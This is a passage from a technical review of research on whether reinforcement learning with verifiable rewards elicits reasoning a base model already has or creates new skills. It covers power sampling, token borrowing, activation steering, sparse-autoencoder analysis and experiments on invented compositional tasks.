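To find out what reinforcement learning takes from pretraining, it helps to control the pretraining. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on general mathematical text plus different amounts of three sets of solved problems. Each set had a style that a program could recognise:

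- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with short programs as solutions, written by GPT-3.5.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, also solved with code, written by the open model Mixtral.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems solved in ordinary language, written by the largest Llama 3.1 model.

They then applied reinforcement learning with GSM-8K problems, rewarding only correct answers. During the first pass over the data, the smaller model switched to writing almost everything in one of its pretraining styles, usually TinyGSM's, and made most of its gain in accuracy. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end. With a stronger KL penalty, the model kept some answers in another style and its pass@64 held steady, while pass@1 was about the same.

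Training with the reward did not always lead a model to its most accurate style. One small model saw TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times in pretraining. It first answered in the OpenMathInstruct1 style 62% of the time and in the TinyGSM style 28%, but settled on the TinyGSM style. When the researchers doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data, the model began with a similar split but settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style, although its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate, and its final accuracy was lower. The billion-parameter model came to prefer ordinary language, which had been its rarest style at the start. With the same reward and problems, the style a model settled on depended on its pretraining data and size.

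The gains also carried over to harder problems. These are the billion-parameter models' scores on MATH-500 before and after training on GSM-8K, for single answers and for the most common of 64 answers:

| Solved problems in pretraining | Single answer | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% → 9.6% | 7.8% → 12.2% |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | 8.6% → 12.6% | 22.6% → 26.0% |
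| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% → 43.6% | 46.2% → 52.8% |
| All three, once each | 33.4% → 43.8% | 48.6% → 54.6% |

The models pretrained on OpenMathInstruct2 gained the most, about 10 points on a single answer, compared with 4 or 5 for the other two. Similar problems in the pretraining data can't fully explain this, because OpenMathInstruct1 also contains problems based on the MATH training set. In three of the four rows, the base model's most common answer was also right more often than the trained model's single answer. Voting doesn't require a checker, so for these small models, 64 attempts from the base model could provide part of the reliability that reinforcement learning provides. Power sampling is meant to provide that reliability by changing how the base model samples.

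The experiment measures style more directly than skill, and the models are tiny by current standards. On recent AIME problems, reinforcement learning barely changed the accuracy of single answers and majority votes but raised pass@64, so it did not always narrow the range of problems a model could solve. The patterns it amplified came from much stronger models, whose solutions Zhao and colleagues had included in the pretraining data.

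## Reproducing the reasoning gain without training the model

If RLVR only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, making those answers more likely in another way should produce the same gain without training. The simplest experiments change only how the base model picks tokens. Others give the base model something from the trained model, such as a few of its words or a direction in its internal state, and measure how well the base model then performs.

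### Power sampling

Under the reweighting formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, drop the reward and use the base model's own probabilities instead. They aim for the distribution

π(y|x) = p₀(y|x)^α / Z(x)

Here p₀ and Z(x) mean the same as in the reweighting formula, and α is a number above 1. With α = 4, the paper's usual setting, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method doesn't check whether an answer is right, so it can help only if the base model tends to give right answers a higher probability than wrong ones.

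Lowering the temperature has a different effect, as a small example adapted from the paper shows. Suppose a model can write only three answers, each two tokens long. It writes AB 40% of the time, and BA and BB 30% of the time each.

| Answer | Base model | Temperature 0.5 | Power sampling, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 40% | 31% | 47% |
| BA | 30% | 35% | 26% |
| BB | 30% | 35% | 26% |

Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution over each token separately. This raises the share of answers that start with B from 60% to 69%, so AB, the single most likely answer, becomes rarer. Power sampling sharpens the distribution over whole answers, so AB becomes more common. In a mathematics problem, B might be a natural-looking first step that leaves the model with no good way to continue.

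Sampling from this distribution directly would require Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. A program picks a random position in the text so far, and the base model rewrites everything from there on.
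3. The program accepts the new version with probability A, and otherwise keeps the old one.
4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats, for up to 16 blocks.

The acceptance probability is

A = min{1, [p₀(new)/p₀(old)]^α · q(old)/q(new)}

where q is the probability that the rewriting step produces a given version. In the example, suppose the current answer is BA and the model, sampling normally from the start, proposes AB. The first factor is (0.4/0.3)² ≈ 1.78, because AB is more likely. The second is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which corrects for the model proposing AB more often. The product is 1.33, so the program always accepts. For a move from AB back to BA, the product is 0.75, and the program accepts three times in four. After many such moves, the answer will be AB about 47% of the time, as the formula requires.

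Because of this rewriting, the sampler generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding for an answer of 679 tokens, the average in their MATH-500 test. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) targets the same distribution by writing several candidates in parallel, regularly dropping the weak ones and copying the strong ones. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored about the same as the original sampler and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 28 times for the original.

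### How close power sampling came to RLVR

Karan and Du compared their sampler with versions of the same models that they trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. These are the scores for a single final answer, in percent:

| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
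| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain for both models. This is good evidence for elicitation, because the method needs no further training, no correct answers and no post-trained model. It also beat GRPO with several samples per problem, where GRPO's answers varied less. But lowering the temperature alone recovered 54% of the gain for one model and 67% for the other.

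Power sampling beat GRPO on programming, but these results are less impressive. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, so the comparison is weak evidence about RLVR for code. The starting scores are also doubtful. The two models have identical scores at temperature 1 on both HumanEval and GPQA, which looks like a copying error. Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, nearly twice the starting score used in this comparison.

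Power sampling's largest margin over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval, came from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which isn't a base model. GRPO training raised the model's MATH-500 score from 40.0% to only 40.6% and lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Because this training run failed, the margin shows little about power sampling.

### A test on newer models and harder problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* repeats the comparison with newer base models and versions of them trained by GRPO without SFT. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct. Ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6.

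| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Power sampling | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.2 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
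| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling added 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH-500, between 18% and 27% of the gain from RLVR, and the trained models still scored about 10 to 11 points higher. On AIME, power sampling did no better than greedy decoding overall, and the trained models scored 6 to 14 points higher. Each AIME has only 30 problems, but the trained model scored higher in all four comparisons.

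On MATH-500, power sampling made Qwen3-4B more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, and ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling did not.

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Karan and Du measured their gains of 21 to 25 points from temperature 1, while the newer study starts from 0.6, which already makes the model favor its more likely tokens. Measured from their own low-temperature scores, Karan and Du's gains on MATH-500 were only 6 to 8 points. The newer study also compared power sampling with stronger trained models. Power sampling raised Qwen3-4B to 73.5%, about what GRPO had achieved with Qwen2.5-7B, but RLVR raised Qwen3-4B to 84.4%.

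Answer length matters too. On the AIME problems, RLVR doubled the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500. Nothing in power sampling favors longer answers, since every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. The newer study also raised the limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192 but kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, so each block was 512 tokens long and the same amount of text got fewer rewrites. More power-sampled answers than ordinary ones got stuck in repetition (13.1% against 6.7%) or never reached a final answer (22.4% against 12.2%). Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors probable text can end up producing it.

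The most important difference is probably the difficulty of the problems. When a model gets 10% of its attempts right, its most likely answers are usually wrong, and favouring them doesn't help. RLVR can promote a rare right answer over a common wrong one, because it rewards only the right one. So the AIME results are good evidence that RLVR does more than amplify the base model's most likely answers, but not that it created new abilities. With 256 attempts per problem, the base Qwen3-4B solved 61.6% of 120 AIME problems and its trained version 61.4%, although blind guessing would have solved about 23% with that many attempts.

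### Whether the samplers reach their target

Samplers that only approximate the power distribution might owe their gains to something simpler, and Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that they do. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 candidates, a few soon carried almost all the weight, so the set was equivalent to about eight equally weighted candidates. By the end, all 64 had grown from six openings. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler behaved much like a search that keeps any change that makes the text more probable.

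They then tried that simpler search directly. Their best-of-N baseline writes several answers at a low temperature and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log probability per token. A variant writes 16 answers at once and, after every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. These are the MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Base model | Chat version |
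|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 39.0% | 73.1% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Best-of-N | 67.2% | 77.0% |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0% | 76.9% |

On the base model, Power-SMC beat low-temperature sampling by 7.5 points, and the simple search with copying nearly matched Power-SMC. On GPQA, Power-SMC's lead over low-temperature sampling was only half a point. The study explains where the sampler's gains come from, but it includes no RLVR models, so it doesn't show how those gains compare with the gains from training.

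To test whether matching the power distribution helps, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models toward it, rewarding them for text the original model found probable. This gave the best results on the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, with 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% for low-temperature sampling. With Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, fine-tuning did worse on MATH-500 than Power-SMC. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B began giving very short answers after fine-tuning. They conclude that a closer match to the power distribution helps only when the model already suits the task.

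The collapse makes sense because any one long solution is far less probable than a bare guess at the answer, and raising both probabilities to the fourth power favors the guess even more. The samplers seem to work on base models partly because they never get close to their target distribution. They do show that base models often give sound solutions a higher probability than other solutions of similar length, and that a search that takes little compute can use this.

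Milder sharpening, with α = 1.5, raised the fine-tuned chat model's pass@k at large k above that of the unsharpened model, so some solutions that the model rarely reached became easier to find. With stronger sharpening, pass@k fell again.

### Letting the trained model choose a few tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* also tests a method that takes some tokens from the trained model. At each step, if both models assign the highest probability to the same next token, the method samples from the base model. Otherwise, it uses the trained model's most probable token. This turns the token-by-token comparison of base and chat models into an experiment, because the base model has to continue from the trained model's tokens.

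The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, this raised Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain across the three pairs of models.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". When the researchers made the base model start with that word and continue alone, its AIME score rose to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain from training. The word contains no mathematics, so training very probably elicited that part of the gain rather than adding it. But adding "I" after "Alright" lowered the score to 11.6%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

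The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. To check whether this gain came merely from committing to one token at these positions, the researchers used the base model's most probable token there instead. This added only 1.5 points to the score with "Alright", so the trained model's particular choices mattered.

Those choices are hard to sum up in a rule. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary words, and only 2.6% involved openings or words of reflection such as "Wait". In one answer, the trained model replaced the start of a new section with "Wait", which led the base model to check for double counting and find the right answer. But when a rule forced "Wait" every time the base model started a section after a formula, its score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

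The mixture also kept some of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. If the second lead is also real, the trained model's token choices can lead to solutions that neither model finds as often alone.

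### Steering the base model's internal state

A second way to borrow from a trained model is to change the base model's internal state while the base model writes every token. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding vectors that represent different kinds of reasoning step, using the reasoning model to help decide when to add them. Venhoff and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the base model can already take these steps and that training teaches it when to take them. However, the share of the reasoning model's performance that this method recovered differed greatly between models trained by reinforcement learning and models distilled by SFT, and they conclude that the two kinds of training teach fundamentally different things.

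Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took the direction from a different model. They ran a small base model and its post-trained version on the same questions and recorded the difference between the two models' internal states. They then fitted a linear map from the small model's internal states to those of a larger base model, used it to translate this direction, and added the result at every layer as the larger model generated its answers.

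In the paper's headline result, a direction from Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on AGIEval Math, a set of exam questions, from 61.1% to 71.3%, while the post-trained 14B model scored 67.8%. This was the largest gain among the 32 mathematics results in the main table, four of which were losses. The post-trained 14B model also scored below the post-trained 4B model on all four tests, which suggests that something in the set-up lowered its scores. With Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, the best transfer raised the AGIEval score from 50.7% to 54.0%, while post-training raised it to 70.6%.

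An easier experiment, which needed no post-trained model, took a steering direction from the difference between two prompts to the same model, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking only for the answer. A direction from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 raised the 14-billion-parameter version's score on a competition mathematics benchmark from 16.0% to 31.2% when the prompt asked only for the answer. Asking the larger model to reason step by step gave 26.8%. For the smallest Gemma 2 model, neither the direction nor the step-by-step prompt helped much. Steering appears to bring out much the same ability that a good prompt can, and fails when that ability is weak.

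### What a guided method can prove

Prompts, temperature, power sampling and best-of-N need only the base model, so any capability they recover was already in it. The only remaining questions are how many attempts were needed and whether the correct answers were reached by luck.

Token replacement gives weaker evidence, because the trained model reads the problem and influences the solution. It supplied only 4 percent of the tokens, but the mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so it supplied some 250 in each, easily enough to convey a plan. If a strong chess player overrode a weaker one's moves once in 25, the weaker player would win more games, but that wouldn't show that he had known the moves all along. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* makes the same point more cautiously, saying that its results don't establish whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning paths that the base model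 lacked.

The experiment does show that the base model can carry out most of a solution once certain decisions have been made for it. To test whether it could have made those decisions itself, one could sample from it at the same positions and measure how often it does. The gain would probably be elicitation if the base model made each decision one time in five, but training would have added something if it made some of them only one time in 100,000.

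A fixed direction is a better guide because, like the 13-parameter adapter, it is the same for every problem and can't contain the solutions, so the base model must have done the mathematics. But as with the adapter, the base model might not have reached the same answers by itself in any realistic number of attempts.

### What changed inside the model

Another approach is to look at what reinforcement learning changes inside a model and then copy only that. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder. In the small Qwen model it studies, the internal state at each token is a list of 1,536 numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that learns to rebuild each list from a few directions in a large fixed set. This one had 12,288 directions, called features,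 and used at most 32 at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the words on which it is most active. One feature was active at arithmetic signs, and another at the start of a new reasoning step.

A single autoencoder, trained on the internal states of the starting model and 12 later checkpoints from GRPO training, kept the meaning of each feature the same throughout. About ten features accounted for most of the change, which was concentrated in the last layers. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic signs, formula boundaries, paragraph breaks and new steps. Those that weakened were active on the objects and units in the problem and on connecting phrases.

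Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the starting model without training it. They then scored each answer twice. The strict score counted an answer as correct only if the right number was inside the required tags, and the lenient score accepted the right number anywhere.

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers with the required tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
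| With features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The strict score more than tripled with training, while the lenient score rose by only about 3 points, well within the margin of error. In one problem, the starting model correctly worked out 7 but left off the tags, so it got no credit. The trained model did the same arithmetic and added the tags. Adding features reproduced this change completely, though the paper's summary puts the share recovered at around 80%. The starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, so the experiment shows the effect of a short round of extra training, not of post-training as a whole.

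In a second test, Du and colleagues took the 29 GSM8K problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but right after reinforcement learning, and sampled 64 answers to each from the base model. It solved all 29 at least once. On average, 23.5% of its samples were correct, so luck can't explain the result. The base model could often solve these problems, even though its greedy answers were wrong. GSM8K is easy, though, so the result is weak evidence about problems that the base model almost never solves.

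Formatting changed quickly, but accuracy improved more slowly and benefited from longer training. Continuing the first experiment for another 2,000 steps without reducing the learning rate raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, and nearly every answer had the right tags. By contrast, about 86% of the total strengthening of features in the original run happened in the first 50 steps.

The researchers also found a small group of features related to arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features made almost no difference. But setting the arithmetic features to a high level in the untrained model added only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the untrained one. A fixed vector can't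 reproduce a pattern that changes during an answer, so steering may underestimate how much capability a model already has.

A few-shot prompt gave them a check that needed no trained model at all:

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Before reinforcement learning, solved examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
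| After reinforcement learning, solved examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On GSM8K, the prompt recovered nearly all of the gain, so elicitation is by far the best explanation there. On MATH-500, it recovered only 9 of 25 points. The examples in the prompt also lowered the trained model's MATH-500 score by 16 points, so they probably suited these problems badly, and a better prompt might have recovered more.

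## Experiments on made-up tasks where the model's prior skills are known

When a post-trained model solves a problem that its base model couldn't, it may have learned something new, or pretraining may have covered something similar. For most models, outsiders can't check which, because the developer keeps the pretraining data private. Invented tasks avoid this problem because researchers make up the skills, decide which ones the model learns before reinforcement learning, and then test whether it acquires the ones they held back. However, these tasks only loosely resemble real mathematics or programming.

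### Combining functions learned separately

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or sorting its characters. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so a model couldn't tell from the name what the function did.

In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the definition of one function at a time and predicted its output for many strings. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 such examples, so that it had to memorise what each function name meant. Training a model on its own correct answers is a form of SFT called rejection fine-tuning.

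In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. One copy practised single functions and another practised nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), both with RLVR. A program rewarded the correct output string. The pairs came from one group of functions and the test problems from another, so the model had never practised any of the tested combinations.

One test problem was func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The functions apply from the inside out:

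- func_2 removes the vowels, which leaves "htk".
- func_14 doubles every character, which gives "hhttkk".
- func_10 alternates lower and upper case, which gives "hHtTkK".

A model trained only with rejection fine-tuning applied one function and answered "hToEk". The copy trained with RLVR on single functions skipped the doubling and answered "hTk". The copy trained on pairs of functions first doubled the wrong string, then went back and got the right answer.

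These are the shares of test problems that each version solved:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RLVR on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RLVR on pairs of nested functions also raised the score on problems with four from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised with more than two. Before this training, over half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting altogether. Afterwards it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

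The pass@k curves are the strongest evidence that RLVR added something. On problems with one or two functions, the RLVR model's lead over the starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. On problems with five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide such gains by mixing hard problems with ones the base model can already solve.

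The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each at most once. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown in the first stage solved 17% of three-number puzzles. RLVR on the string task alone raised this to 35% when the training included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% when it used single functions. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely, whatever its training on strings.

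Combining functions may not have been a new skill for this model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had presumably read a great deal of code with nested function calls before the experiment. The first stage then gave it over 100,000 examples that each used exactly one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. RLVR on pairs of functions could have mostly undone that habit. This would fit both the main type of failure and the starting model's ability to solve many two-function problems given enough attempts.

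By the standard of accessible support, RLVR elicited the ability to combine two functions and created the ability to combine five, much as in the earlier example of a 20-step solution. Accuracy still roughly halved with each added function, which may be partly because some functions make the strings several times longer.

### The edge of what a model can do

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled pretraining as well. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals, each requiring 2 to 10 operations. Because a program generated the problems, another program could check every step of a solution. An answer counted as correct only if all its steps were right, so lucky guesses could not inflate pass@k.

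The researchers then ran RLVR on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. The ranges of 11 to 14 operations worked best:

| Operations in the test problem | Base model, 128 attempts | After RLVR on 11 to 14 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | solves nearly all | pass@1 rises, pass@128 doesn't |
| 11 to 14 | solves some | pass@128 rises |
| 15 to 20 | solves almost none | pass@128 rises |

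The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. RLVR on the easiest problems (7 to 10 operations) or the hardest (17 to 20) made little progress, and the reward levelled off early.

This is because GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group. If all the attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. It learns only from problems that it sometimes solves, a range that Zhang and colleagues call the model's "edge of competence". They advise developers to choose problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and to choose again as it improves.

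Yuan's team uses this result to reconcile the opposing findings about RLVR. The teams of Yue and Zhao tested models mainly on mathematics and code, which pretraining had covered well, and found little or no gain when models had many attempts at each problem. Yuan's team tested combinations that pretraining had hardly covered and found large gains. The explanation also fits Wen and colleagues' finding that RLVR made more difference on the hard AIME problems than on MATH-500.

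It doesn't fit every result. When Yue's team compared six algorithms on competition problems, the base model's pass@256 left plenty of room for improvement, but RLVR hardly raised it. The unsolved problems may have been too hard for the model, or the training set too small.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that RLVR on 204,800 problems with six attempts each takes as much computation as training on 4.2 billion tokens, or 42% of what pretraining took. OpenAI's argument that InstructGPT's post-training was too small to teach the model much therefore doesn't apply to reinforcement learning at this scale.

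### How much pretraining has to supply

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of one setting the model saw in pretraining, where it saw only the setting's simplest problems, with two operations each. They then ran RLVR on problems of up to 20 operations, half of them in that setting. When the setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, RLVR did not improve the model there. At 1%, RLVR improved it even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

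This is good evidence that RLVR needs some prior skill to build on, but 1% of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million. The content of the examples also mattered. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough for the skill to carry over when the examples covered the full range from 2 to 20 operations.

RLVR on problems of 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 on the hardest problems most, by over 22 points, when about 20% of the pretraining problems came from the upper end of the 2-to-10-operation range. With a larger share of these problems in pretraining, the base model was already better and RLVR added less, but the final score was still higher. A small gain from RLVR can therefore simply mean that the model had learned more in pretraining.

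Zhang and colleagues also tested how to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training, which was next-token prediction on problems of 11 to 14 operations, and RLVR on the same kind of problem. Mostly mid-training with a little RLVR gave the best single-attempt scores on those problems. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, a short period of mid-training followed by much more RLVR worked better, beating RLVR alone by 10.8 points. A developer who skips mid-training may therefore underestimate what RLVR can do. Comparing only the first pretraining checkpoint with the finished model may also lead developers to attribute gains from mid-training to RLVR.

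### When no complete solution turns up

A model that can do every step of a task might still never combine them. Qu proposes measuring both abilities before post-training starts. The first measure is pass@k on complete solutions, with k as large as the compute budget allows. The second is the success rate on the weakest step, since one unreliable step can make the whole solution fail. To find it, researchers give the model the correct state before each step, tell it which operation to carry out, and record how often it succeeds.

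The two measures give three regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Single steps | What post-training can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | model sometimes finds them | reliable | RLVR makes them more frequent |
| Composition-limited | rare or absent | reliable | RLVR works only if some attempts succeed |
| Acquisition-limited | rare or absent | at least one unreliable | supervised training probably has to come first |

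If a model produces complete solutions but fails on the individual steps, Qu takes this as a sign that the test is wrong. The model may be solving the problem another way or repeating a memorised answer.

To test the framework, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 47215 into 72154 and then 02154. The reverse order gives 72157. The test problems took two to four steps and used both operations.

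Qu gave each model different supervised training and then the same 150 updates of RLVR. The cells show pass@1, in percent, on 150 new problems before and after RLVR. "Mixed examples" are worked problems that use both operations.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
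| Both, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| One, plus 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |

In the second row, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. RLVR then had no effect on the two Qwen models. As few as 100 mixed examples were enough for RLVR to start working.

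Qu found in the training logs why Gemma seems to be an exception. Before RLVR, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those only once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts, and it was enough for RLVR to raise the score to 47.6%. A test on 150 problems had missed such rare successes, which shows how hard it is to establish that a base model "can't" do something.

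The last row is harder for the framework to explain. These models had seen the second operation only inside mixed examples and got it right 0 to 1% of the time when asked for it alone. RLVR still improved them, and they used the operation correctly in complete solutions. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that measuring single steps predicts anything beyond what pass@k already predicts, so pass@k on the training problems may be the more useful test.

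Other experiments support the claim that RLVR needs some successes to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. After SFT that included chains of two problems, RLVR extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the SFT data contained no chains, RLVR made no progress, although the model could solve the individual problems. The paper notes that this is in tension with the work of Yuan's team. The results may differ because Yuan's model practised pairs, which it could already sometimes solve, while these models had to start with chains of three or more.

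*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used string functions nested four deep. RLVR alone stayed below 3% accuracy. When supervised training on combinations came first, it brought the model to about 40% across all 21 functions, and RLVR then raised accuracy to about 50%, with half the total training budget.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on writing programs from a fixed set of building blocks. SFT gave the models the ability to combine the blocks, provided the examples had no shortcut solutions. RLVR preserved that ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. The models did have successes to learn from, so this result conflicts directly with the gains Yuan's team reports on longer chains. Programs and string functions may differ in how easily a model can extend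 them.

### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

Combining two known functions in the order the problem specifies is only modestly novel. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) asked whether RLVR could produce a method absent from the pretraining data. They invented a grammar of 20 symbols, each of which can expand into one to three longer strings. If b expands into dff, a model may also contract dff back into b. They pretrained a small model from scratch on long random sequences of these expansions and contractions, one rule at a time.

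In the RLVR task, the model got a long string and had to contract it to the single symbol it came from, using at most 256 tokens. The easiest problems fit within this limit when solved one rule at a time. At each harder level, this method needed one more step than the limit allowed, so the model had to find a shorter one.

Within 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 10 of the 16 easiest problems, 3 of 16 at the next level, 1 of 16 at the third, and none at the two hardest levels. After RLVR, the model solved problems at all five levels within 16 attempts, including the two that training had left out.

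It did so by inventing two kinds of shortcut. Suppose the rules allow ae to become c, and bc to become a. Applying both rules in turn changes bae into bc and then a, but the trained model learned to write a directly. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a macro. In the other kind, the model contracts two separate parts of the string at once. Macros became common only after about 5,000 training steps, so a short training run would not have shown this. They outnumbered single-rule steps after about 12,500, and by the end of training the model was mostly reusing macros it had found earlier.

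Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, then stalled. It also produced shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules of the grammar. The difference lies in how the two methods treat failures. Suppose G attempts at a problem include n successes, and some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The formula for GRPO's advantages implies that training makes the feature more common if

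k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n) > 0

and less common if the difference is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an illegal shortcut appears in one success and six failures, the difference is 0.25 − 0.5, so GRPO suppresses the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning throws the failures away and trains the model to copy the successful answer, illegal shortcut included.

Macros emerged when the pretraining sequences often contained several contractions in a row. A control version with just as many contractions overall but fewer runs of them produced hardly any macros. So although the pretraining data contained no macros, it had to contain the chains of contractions that macros compress.

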